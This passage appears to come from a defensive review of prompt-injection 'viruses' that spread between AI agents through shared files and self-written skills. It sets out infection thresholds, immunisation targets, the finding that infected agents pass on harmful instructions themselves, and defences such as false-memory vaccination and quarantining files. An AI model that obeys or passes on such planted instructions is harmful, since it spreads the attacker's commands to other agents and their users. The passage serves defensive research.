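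For agents, the threshold can give a rough target. If agents mixed evenly, the values of 1.3 to 2.1 in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would mean that a defender had to make between 23% and 52% of them immune. This assumes that the attacker doesn't improve the prompt or keep adding new copies. *EVOMAL* (2026) models harmful instructions spreading through the skills that coding agents write for themselves, and its extinction result assumes that the attacker has gone. If ten infected skills remain and each produces an average of half a new one per round, the chance that any survive after ten rounds is at most 1%. This limit isn't guaranteed if an attacker is still adding skills.

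Defenders also have to treat agents other than the one where the attack began. *INFA-Guard* (2026) found in experiments that infected agents spread harmful information themselves, and argues that defences should cover them as well as the attacker's agents. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested vaccinating agents with false memories of having safely handled harmful prompts. Wu, Ying and colleagues report that the defences that limited the spread in Peigné and Kniejski's study could also make the agents worse at working together, a drawback much like that of false positives.

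A few files caused much of the spread among the simulated assistants, so checking the most widely shared files first could prevent many infections with little effort. A company that discovers an outbreak should also quarantine infected files before it resets its agents' memories, or the same prompt may reinfect the agents as soon as they resume work.
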